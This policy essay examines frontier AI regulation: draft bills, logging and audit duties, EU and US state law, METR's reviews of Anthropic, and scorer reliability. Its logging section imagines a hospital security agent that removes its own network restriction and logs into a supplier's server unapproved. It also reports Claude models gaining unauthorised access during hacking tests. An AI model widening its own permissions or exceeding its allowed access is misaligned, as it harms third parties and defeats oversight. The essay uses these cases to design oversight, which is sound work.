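Critics question the motive behind Amodei's plan. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to suit itself. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had responded to Amodei's earlier essay by asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei's plan isn't simply self-regulation, because it includes outside tests and government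 powers. Still, the details could favour Anthropic, and the company's own draft bill gave critics some evidence for this concern.

Politico published that draft in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would have independent evaluators register with the US Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluator would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

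Anthropic's draft bill sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) contrasts it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. That bill also requires outside evaluation, but it includes standards or licensing for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. This is a serious weakness, because it would leave the quality of the tests to the company that pays for them.

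Even after a bad result, the Commerce Department could stop a release only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm severe enough to meet California's definition of catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from letting the release go ahead.

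A ban should require more evidence than a test, and going to court protects a company from officials who want to punish it for other reasons. But "imminent" is a hard standard to meet before release, when no attacker has the model yet. If the court considers only the harm from blocking a release, it may allow models that are more likely than not to do serious damage.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The company has promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. Even Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security and containment failures.

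Australia plans to require companies developing frontier AI to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls during development and use, and report incidents quickly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the plan on 10 November, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system.

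Australia's announcement covers developers of "the most technologically advanced models", but the government has not set a date for introducing the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Lawmakers still have to decide who is covered by the testing duty, what evaluators can see and whether a bad test result stops a release.

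In Britain, Parliament and the government disagree about mandatory testing. In September, the AI minister told the chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In November, the committee identified ten gaps, including no safety evidence before release, no independent checks on companies' claims, and no legal power to demand access to a model or halt its use. On 5 December, Metreweli called for developers to give independent researchers access before commercial release, as companies do in aviation and medicine. The next day, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent testing.

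Reynolds argued that most advanced AI comes from the United States and China, so a British law would do little to constrain it and could leave Britain without access to the technology, including tools it needs for its defence. Business Quarter reports that the government would rather seek common rules through its G20 presidency in 2027, although Prime Minister Andy Burnham has kept open the option of acting before those talks end.

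If Britain demands tests that no other country requires, a developer might release its model there late or not at all. That risk is much smaller if Britain accepts the evaluations that companies already carry out for the EU. British regulators would then see the evidence before release at little extra cost to developers, but they would also inherit the Code's exceptions and its vague rule on access.

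## Mandatory logging and independent audit

Tests before release cover only the situations that testers think of. Once a system is in use, the best evidence of what it did is its audit log, the automatic record of its actions. An independent auditor can check whether the log is complete and whether the developer's claims match it. A law can require both logging and audits, but one missing field in the log can lead investigators to the wrong conclusion.

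### Reconstructing an event

Suppose a hospital runs an AI agent every night to look for weaknesses in its own network. One morning a supplier complains that somebody at the hospital logged in to its billing server at 02:14. A full log would contain these fields:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:07 on 3 March | The entry matches the supplier's own records |
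| Model version | Version 4.1 | Which model the developer should retest |
| Input | "Find weak passwords on our network" | What the hospital asked for |
| Output | "This server uses the same password, so I will check it too" | The reason the agent gave |
| Tool call | Login to the supplier's billing server | What the agent did |
| Permissions | May contact any address | What the agent's limits were at 02:14 |
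| Human approval | None | Nobody agreed to the login |
| Changes to settings | At 01:52 the agent's own account changed "hospital network only" to "any address" | How the agent came to have such wide permissions |

The last row shows the investigator that the agent removed its own restriction 22 minutes before the login, so the developer has to find out whether other customers' copies do the same. Without that row, the agent would seem to have stayed within its limits, and the hospital would look careless for setting them so wide. The row must also name the account that made the change, so that the investigator can tell whether it was the agent or a member of staff.

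A model's output is usually partly random, so an investigator who has only the input can't rerun the job and expect the same result. If the developer has since updated the model and nobody recorded the version, new tests may reveal little about the version that ran the job. The agent's stated reason is the weakest evidence in the table, because it may not be what caused the action.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It searched about 141,000 stored transcripts and found three cases, but the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August, while collecting records to share with the evaluation group METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.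 Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The January incident was more than six months old when Anthropic found it, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence. The testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. A reliable record of each test's actual network settings would probably have made the first search easier. Because a Claude model did most of the reading, an outside auditor might want to repeat part of the search with human reviewers or another company's model.

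### Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26 gives deployers, the organisations that use the systems, the same duty for the logs they control. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

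Article 12 lists specific contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other uses, the provider has to work out which events to log. An agent widening its own permissions ought to be one of them, but the article doesn't mention permissions or tool calls.

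Splitting the duty can also leave each party with only part of the evidence. If the hospital's agent ran on the provider's computers, the provider might hold the inputs and outputs while the hospital held the network records. An investigator could match the two sets of records only if both had accurate timestamps or a shared job number.

All three articles apply to high-risk systems, a category based on a system's intended use, not on a capability score. Annex III lists uses such as sorting job applications and deciding who gets public benefits, and Annex I covers AI in products such as medical devices. A simple program that ranks CVs therefore needs a log, while the hospital's security agent probably doesn't, even though it could do far more damage. General-purpose models with systemic risk have separate duties, which don't include the ones in these three articles.

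None of the three articles applies yet. The European Union's July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that starts selling a CV-ranking program to private employers in November 2027 might therefore never have to add a log. The amendment also stopped the three articles from applying directly to machinery. For other Annex I products, the Commission can limit Articles 12 and 19 where existing safety law protects people at least as well.

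The delay was partly due to late technical standards, as the European Union acknowledged in the amendment's preamble. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft of the standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, in 2025. Following a standard gives a provider a legal presumption of compliance only once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, each provider has to write its own list of fields to log, and an inspector may disagree with it.

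### Grading the log by score

The EU's six-month minimum is the same for every high-risk system. A regulator with a rubric could ask for more as the score rises. Under the example rubric for intrusion and autonomy, where the coding assistant scored 2 and the overnight agent scored 4, the duties might look like this:

| Score | Keep for | Detail | Protection against tampering | Access for inspectors |
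|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 6 months | Times, model version and errors | Ordinary backups | Within a month of a request |
| 2 | 1 year | Also tool calls, permissions, approvals and changes to settings | Storage that allows new entries but no edits | Within a week |
| 3 to 4 | 3 years | Also full inputs and outputs | The same, plus an hourly fingerprint held by an outside body | Within a day |

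The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from each entry and the code of the entry before it. Changing one entry changes every later code, so a developer that has given the latest code to an outside body can't rewrite older entries without detection. The method does not detect an event that nobody recorded, so a program that the agent can't alter should write the log.

Storage cost is probably the weakest objection to detailed logs, at least for text. If an agent does a million jobs a day and each produces 200 kilobytes of logs, a year of logs is 73 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing them for another year would cost about $17,500. Searching them can cost much more. If it cost 5 cents to have a model read a transcript, reading 9.2 million of them would cost $460,000.

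Privacy is a more serious objection, because a full log contains whatever people typed, including medical questions and passwords. A regulator could require developers to keep tool calls, permissions and settings for three years, but the text for only six months unless somebody reports an incident. That would be enough for the hospital inquiry, where the key evidence was a change to a setting, but an inquiry into whether a system helped with biological weapons would need the text. How long a developer keeps the text should therefore depend on which property produced the high score, and a single total doesn't show this.

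Logs also create a security risk. The hospital agent's log lists the hospital's weak passwords, which a thief could use. Encryption helps, particularly if the developer and an outside body each hold part of the key. Trade secrets are easier to protect, since inspectors can read sensitive records on the company's premises without taking copies.

Inspectors need a legal right to see the records. The EU's July amendment lets the AI Office enter business premises, copy records and question staff. These powers cover most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those in very large online platforms. The Office can also order a company to retain data, which helps once somebody suspects a problem but can't recover logs the company has already deleted.

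### What an independent auditor checks

An auditor can examine several things, and each needs different access:

- To check records, the auditor compares the log with a source the developer doesn't control, such as the supplier's server. The auditor can also have the agent perform a harmless action and see whether it appears in the log.
- To check tests, the auditor needs the model, the instructions and the raw results, including results from abandoned runs.
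- To check controls, the auditor needs to watch them work. If a company says it can stop an agent within a minute, somebody should try.
- To check a claim such as "the risk is low", the auditor needs all of this, as well as the company's reasoning and any evidence against it.

Auditors can check some of this with little work by sampling. Suppose a company promises that staff will review every alert about its agents, but staff ignore 1 percent of them. An auditor who examines 200 alerts at random has about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one of the ignored alerts (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The auditor has to draw the sample from the complete list, because a company that picks the 200 alerts itself can leave out the ones its staff ignored.

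The company usually pays for the audit, and banning payments that depend on the result removes only the most obvious conflict of interest. If an auditor earns $2 million a year from a client and hopes to keep it for ten years, a harsh report could cost the auditor up to $20 million. Canadian departments that choose their own peer reviewers create a similar, smaller problem. A regulator could instead assign auditors for a fixed term and charge the company. The July amendment takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside assessment before sale. The Commission entrusts the assessment to an approved body, which the provider pays directly.

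Independence is also hard to protect in such a small field. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* notes in its list of contributors that one author has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI and another author now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. Such moves are normal and can spread expertise. A rule barring auditors from working for a developer for several years before or after an audit would leave fewer qualified people to choose from.

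### Audit duties in California, New York and Illinois

*Regulating the Frontier* (John Bailey, American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Only the Illinois law also requires an audit, which Latham & Watkins calls the law's most significant departure from the other two.

| Duty of large developers | California | New York | Illinois |
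|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | No | From January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large developer if that is later |

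Under the Illinois General Assembly's audit rules, the auditor needs access to people with technical expertise in the safety of these models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.

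Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology changing as fast as AI. Audits suit that approach because an outsider checks whether the developer kept its published promises. But if those promises are vague, the developer could get a clean report on a dangerous model.

The audit also covers only the section of the law on frameworks and disclosures. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported its incidents on time. The audited section also doesn't require a log of what a model does, so an auditor could find full compliance at a company that had no way to reconstruct the hospital login.

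The law leaves unclear how much of the report state officials will see. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access, but here the law again refers to a report "with redactions". However, another clause exempts unredacted reports in officials' possession from public records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to hold some. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

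Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. If so, the Illinois audit will affect every large developer that operates there, wherever it is based. California may follow, since Governor Gavin Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight on 18 November, along with baseline safety standards and emergency power to shut AI systems down (Rubio-Licht, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, 2026).

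### What METR could establish at Anthropic

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic were voluntary, but they indicate what an outside reviewer can learn. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its conclusion about misaligned models with eight numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. METR's October assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the company's internal version of the report.

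That was enough for the reviewers to test the reasoning. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They could also compare the internal report with the public one, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

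However, the reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Because they had only the report, they couldn't take their own sample of logs or rerun a test, and had to trust Anthropic's account of the logs and tests. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, but a veto might have kept the public from learning that the review existed.

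METR has better terms for its later work. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the employee-like access that Anthropic announced on 15 October covers six METR staff, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different dangers, so the extra access may not explain the more critical finding.

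METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists but have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR acknowledges that much of it could support several interpretations.

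Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies seldom make standardised claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a good argument against relying on an auditor's certificate that a model is safe, but it applies much less to checking whether a log is complete or whether a company ran the tests it promised. Auditors could begin those checks now. For disputed claims about risk, a law could give the regulator the unredacted evidence and let it appoint a second reviewer, so that the conclusion doesn't rest on one group's judgement.

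## Whether different scorers reach the same score

Two people can apply the same rubric to the same system and get different scores, sometimes because they read an anchor differently. In the example rubric for intrusion and autonomy, a system gets a 1 for autonomy if a person approves only purchases and deletions. If an agent asks for approval before it deletes a file but not before it overwrites one, a scorer who counts overwriting as deletion might give it a 2, while another gives it a 1.

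Scores also vary between runs of the same test, because a model's output is partly random. If a model has an even chance of completing each of 20 practice break-ins, it will complete 10 or more, which earns a 2 for skill, in about 59 percent of tests. In nearly all the others it will get a 1.

The set-up of a test also affects the score. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) used items from published safety tests, both in their original form and in invented work situations with background documents and some pressure to finish the task. On the original items, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 79 out of 100 for safety and Z.ai's GLM 5 scored 80. In the invented situations, Gemma fell to 66 and GLM 5 rose to 86. A reviewer judged that 28 of 32 sampled situations still tested the original harm, so changes in what the items tested probably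 explain only a small part of the gap.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two scorers each decide whether 100 systems are above a threshold.

| | Second scorer: above | Second scorer: below |
|---|---|---|
| First scorer: above | 12 | 8 |
| First scorer: below | 8 | 72 |

They agree on 84 systems, which sounds good. But each of them puts only 20 systems above the threshold, so they would often agree even if they picked those 20 at random. They would both choose "above" for 4 percent of systems (0.2 × 0.2) and "below" for 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8), which makes 68 percent agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that they achieve:

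Kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the scorers agree no more than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for more than two scorers.

Even kappa can make a rubric look more reliable than it is. If the regulator added 100 restaurant chatbots that both scorers correctly put below the threshold, agreement would rise from 84 to 92 percent and kappa from 0.50 to 0.56. For the same 16 systems, though, the legal duty would still depend on who did the scoring. A regulator should therefore measure agreement separately for systems near the threshold. It should also be wary of weighted versions of kappa, which give partial credit when scorers are one level apart, because one level can determine whether a duty applies.

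### How consistently people score software flaws

CVSS, the severity scale for software flaws, is the closest comparable rubric with a long record. Scorers choose levels for a flaw's features, and a calculator uses a formula to turn those levels into a score. Critics dispute the formula, but scorers can reach different scores only if they chose different levels.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each from short descriptions. One flaw let an attacker take over a computer with a malicious PDF. About 60 percent of the scorers classed this as a local attack, and 40 percent classed it as a network attack, since the victim might receive the file by email. Scorers also disagreed about "scope", which is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. One participant compared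 asking ten people about scope to "10 coin tosses", and the scorers split roughly 60 to 40 on all five flaws examined on that point.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their flaws again, mixed with two new ones.

| Flaw | Same severity | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious script stored on a website | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Web server that reveals its version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
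| Malicious PDF | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protection for a login cookie | 12 | 8 | 7 |

Participants changed the severity band in 51 of 118 cases, or 43 percent, and 68 percent of participants changed at least one. They lowered the band 24 times and raised it 27 times, so they hadn't simply become stricter. Wunder and colleagues chose these flaws because experts found them hard to score. The rates are therefore probably higher than for ordinary flaws, but a regulator's disputes will mostly be about hard cases too.

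Official scorers also disagree. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the scores that 43,997 flaws received from NVD and from the organisation that registered the flaw. The two scores differed for 26,931 flaws, or 61 percent. Microsoft gave conflicting ratings within 75 of 159 groups of flaws that had identical descriptions, were of the same type and affected the same product.

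Some of this disagreement is legitimate. A company that ships software with extra protections switched on may correctly rate a flaw as less severe than NVD does. Flaws with the same template description may also differ in ways that only the company knows. NVD's analysts told Zhang and colleagues that they may have to assume the worst when information is missing. An AI regulator could face the same problem if the developer scored the finished product with its filters and an outside laboratory scored the model without them. The rubric has to specify which version it covers.

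Using a different rubric can change the result even more. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* found that CVSS agreed with two other systems for ranking software flaws only about as much as expected by chance (a kappa of about zero), which is less surprising because the systems measure different things.

### Percentage scores for safety frameworks

Several groups have scored the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria. The totals ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

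One researcher drafted the scores for three of the four parts of the rubric, and another drafted the fourth. Two more reviewed all the scores, and the team repeated the process until few disagreements remained. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but we can't tell from agreement reached after discussion how often people would have agreed if they had scored separately.

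Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between "partially addressed" (25 percent) and "moderately addressed" (50 percent) is not always sharp. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. If all the criteria had equal weight, moving three of them across that boundary would reverse the order. In another rating, AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, partly because it considered more than the frameworks. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

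*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes grades from A to F, warns that criteria that are hard to measure may produce inconsistent scores. Among other measures, it suggests a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their grades. If the organisers kept the first set of grades, they could measure how much the experts initially disagreed and how the discussion changed their grades.

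*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) measured agreement between people who scored the same material separately. Volunteers scored how developers and others reported on the social effects of AI models, and pairs of volunteers gave the same score in 333 of 390 cases. The agreement statistic alpha was 0.75 for reports published at a model's release and 0.83 for later reports.

All these rubrics score documents, not AI systems. Scorers may agree more easily on documents because they all read the same text, whereas two laboratories testing the same model may see it behave differently.

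### Language models as scorers

A thorough test can produce more responses than people can read. Emmerson and colleagues had two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, grade about 12,000 responses from the models under test. Kappa between the two model graders was 0.83. On a sample that people also graded, kappa was 0.78 and 0.79 between the model graders and the people, and 0.82 between the people.

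This is encouraging, but the human sample had only 95 responses, five of them about loss of control. For manipulation, agreement between models and people was lower, at 0.66 and 0.71. Anthropic's model also refused to grade 12 of the sampled responses, which is a practical problem for a rubric about dangerous material. And agreement can't reveal a bias that both graders share. The companies that made the graders ranked first and second, which could reflect such a bias but may only mean that their models are safer.

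Medical studies suggest that clear anchors help language models agree too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models from different families graded the importance of items in clinical notes. With a written rubric, their kappa was 0.66. Without one, even two models from the same family reached only 0.18. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) found an alpha of 0.53 to 0.71 for risks with explicit verbal signs, such as stated dosages, and less agreement where the scorer needed clinical judgement.

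The way researchers check a model's scores also affects how much agreement they find. In *RubRIX* (2026), which scored risks in AI advice to carers, reviewers accepted the model's judgement in 137 of 150 cases. But they saw each judgement before deciding whether it was appropriate, which probably produces more agreement than scoring the cases independently.

A regulator would have to keep the grading model's version and instructions the same. Otherwise, a developer could fail under one version and pass under the next without changing its own system. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that commercial models' scores for AI legislation vary with both version and instructions.

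### When the uncertainty spans the threshold

Suppose the law requires red-teaming for any model that can break into at least 50 percent of a certain kind of network. Testers try a model once on each of 50 practice networks, and it succeeds on 23, or 46 percent. Another 50 networks would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 percent of repeated tests. A simple version is:

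0.46 ± 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 50) = 0.46 ± 0.14

The interval runs from 32 to 60 percent, so the test hasn't settled which side of the threshold the model is on. The law could handle this in several ways:

- **Use the estimate.** The model scored 46 percent, so there is no duty. This rule is simple, but a model with a true rate of 52 percent would escape about one time in three.
- **Use the upper bound.** The true rate could plausibly be 60 percent, so the duty applies. With 50 networks, a model would escape only with 18 successes or fewer. With 500 networks it could have up to 228, so developers would have a reason to test more thoroughly.
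- **Retest.** The testers add networks until the whole interval is on one side. If the model kept succeeding 46 percent of the time, this would take about 600 networks in all.

A retesting rule has to count every result. If a developer could repeat the 50-network test three times and submit the lowest score, a model with a true rate of 52 percent would fall below the threshold about 70 percent of the time.

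For a duty as cheap as red-teaming, the best default is probably to apply it when the upper bound is above the threshold, with a right to pay for more tests. A mistaken ban does far more harm, so a regulator might impose one only if the lower bound is above the threshold. The interval covers only the variation between networks and runs. It doesn't account for the possibility that other testers would have written better instructions, or that scorers would disagree about what counts as a break-in.

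### Ways to make scores more consistent

There is little evidence that training scorers helps. Wunder and colleagues found no benefit from official CVSS courses, although very few participants had taken one. Years of experience also made no difference. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30 percent of participants had never read them. A regulator could put the guidance for each anchor on the scoring form, where scorers can't easily miss it.

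Worked reference cases look more promising. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people practised on two examples, then scored threats to a payment system for AI agents. Pairs of scorers chose the same severity band 92 percent of the time. Alpha was 0.80, but with only 25 threats its interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98. Every scorer had practised on the examples, so the study can't show how much they helped. The most useful reference cases would be those just above and just below each boundary, such as the agent that overwrites files without asking.

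Narrow questions also help different scorers reach the same score. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), scores for specific behaviour in a consultation were more reproducible than several of the broad ratings.

A regulator can also average the scores of several people. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated advice about diabetes. A single clinician's rating had a reliability of 0.27, where 1 is perfect, and the average of three clinicians' ratings had a reliability of 0.53. By the standard formula for averaging, it would take 11 clinicians to reach 0.8, so using extra scorers to make up for an unclear anchor is expensive.

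The scorers should not see each other's results. Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of disagreement were about eight times higher when the other organisation published its score first than when NVD did. One possible reason is that organisations tend to follow an NVD score that is already public.

The law also needs a rule for when scorers disagree. If the higher of the two scores counts, the duty would cover 28 of the 100 systems. If both scorers must place a system over the threshold, it would cover only 12. Adding a third scorer would give a number in between, at extra cost. As with confidence intervals, counting the higher score suits duties that are cheap to meet better than it suits bans.

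A regulator can also write the rubric as rules that a computer executes. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) built such a system for AI security in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. A person inspects specified files and scores each safeguard from 0 to 3, and a program then calculates how feasible each of 54 kinds of attack is. Huang and colleagues used another program to check the rules for faults across every possible combination of scores. Its 302 checks found none and confirmed, for example, that strengthening a safeguard never makes the system rate an attack as more feasible.

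The program always gives the same result for the same inputs, but people supply those inputs. When two assessors separately scored 15 safeguards in each of two software projects, they agreed on only 18 of the 30 scores, a kappa of 0.41. They often disagreed where a document described a safeguard but no file showed that it was in force. When the evidence was still ambiguous, they kept the lower score, which is the cautious choice for a safeguard. Assessors scoring danger would need to keep the higher score to be equally cautious.

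These disagreements may affect the results more than Huang and colleagues expect. They expect little effect because all but one of the disagreements were by a single level. But in 7 of the 12, one assessor gave a zero and the other didn't, and the rules rate an attack as most feasible whenever an essential protection scores zero.

Scorers could agree completely on the inputs and still be wrong. If a developer reports that a person approves every action when nobody does, the program will calculate the same wrong score every time. For some properties, a regulator could have the program read the permission settings directly from the product, which would remove one source of error. Somebody would still have to check that those settings control what the system can do.

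## Whether a high score predicts danger

Even when scorers agree, a regulator still has to check the rubric's validity, or how well its scores reflect real danger. It can look for four kinds of evidence:

| What the regulator checks | How the rubric for intrusion and autonomy could fail |
|---|---|
| Whether the rubric covers the relevant dangers | A model that helps with biological weapons but can't hack gets 0 for skill |
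| Whether each test measures what its name suggests | Every practice network has the same flaw, so the test measures knowledge of that flaw |
| Whether scores agree with better measurements | High-scoring systems do no better than others on a full copy of a hospital's network |
| Whether scores predict later harm | Most attackers turn out to have used low-scoring systems |

Experts can check coverage by reading the rubric, and a regulator with enough money can commission better measurements. Evidence about later harm is the hardest to get, because serious harm from AI is rare and regulators try to prevent it.

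### How AI benchmarks measure up

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. Only 53 percent of the articles introducing these benchmarks gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most (78 percent) defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 31 percent of the articles compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

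Some of these faults could mislead a regulator. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, so a model that can break into a network might fail because it formatted its answer incorrectly. Others reuse exam questions. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score won't predict how well a model handles harder numbers.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024 on many kinds of abilities, so its percentages may not hold for the tests of dangerous capabilities that companies and governments use now. The percentages are also approximate, because when two reviewers read the same article, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52.

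*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer help to tell models apart. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. A regulator could drop the easy questions and keep the hard ones, but it would still need evidence that the hard ones predict anything outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark results alone don't reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

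### Rare dangers and small numbers

Suppose 4 of 200 models are dangerous, and a rubric classifies 90 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of harmless ones correctly. On average, it would sort them like this:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 3.6 | 19.6 | 23.2 |
| Below the threshold | 0.4 | 176.4 | 176.8 |

The rubric flags about 23 models, of which about 4 are dangerous. Most flagged models are harmless because there are so many more harmless models to flag by mistake. The rubric is still informative, since a flagged model has about a 1 in 6 chance of being dangerous, compared with about 1 in 440 for an unflagged one.

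Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such a rubric, because one that never flagged anything would classify 196 of the 200 models (98 percent) correctly while missing all four dangerous ones.

In practice, the regulator has to estimate the detection rate from the dangerous models it knows about. Suppose the rubric catches all four. A rubric with a true detection rate of only 47 percent would also do that about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴), so the regulator can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is at least about 47 percent. To show with the same confidence that it is at least 90 percent, the regulator would need the rubric to catch 29 dangerous models without missing one. If one model in 50 is dangerous, that takes about 1,450 models. GovAI's highest forecast for the number of models above the EU's compute threshold at the end of 2028 is 306. The dangerous models might also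 be closely related to one another, in which case catching all four would be even weaker evidence.

False positives are easier to measure because regulators can study 196 harmless models. A regulator will therefore soon have good evidence that its rubric burdens harmless developers, but may wait many years for equally good evidence about the dangers it misses. This difference in evidence is not a reason to raise the threshold.

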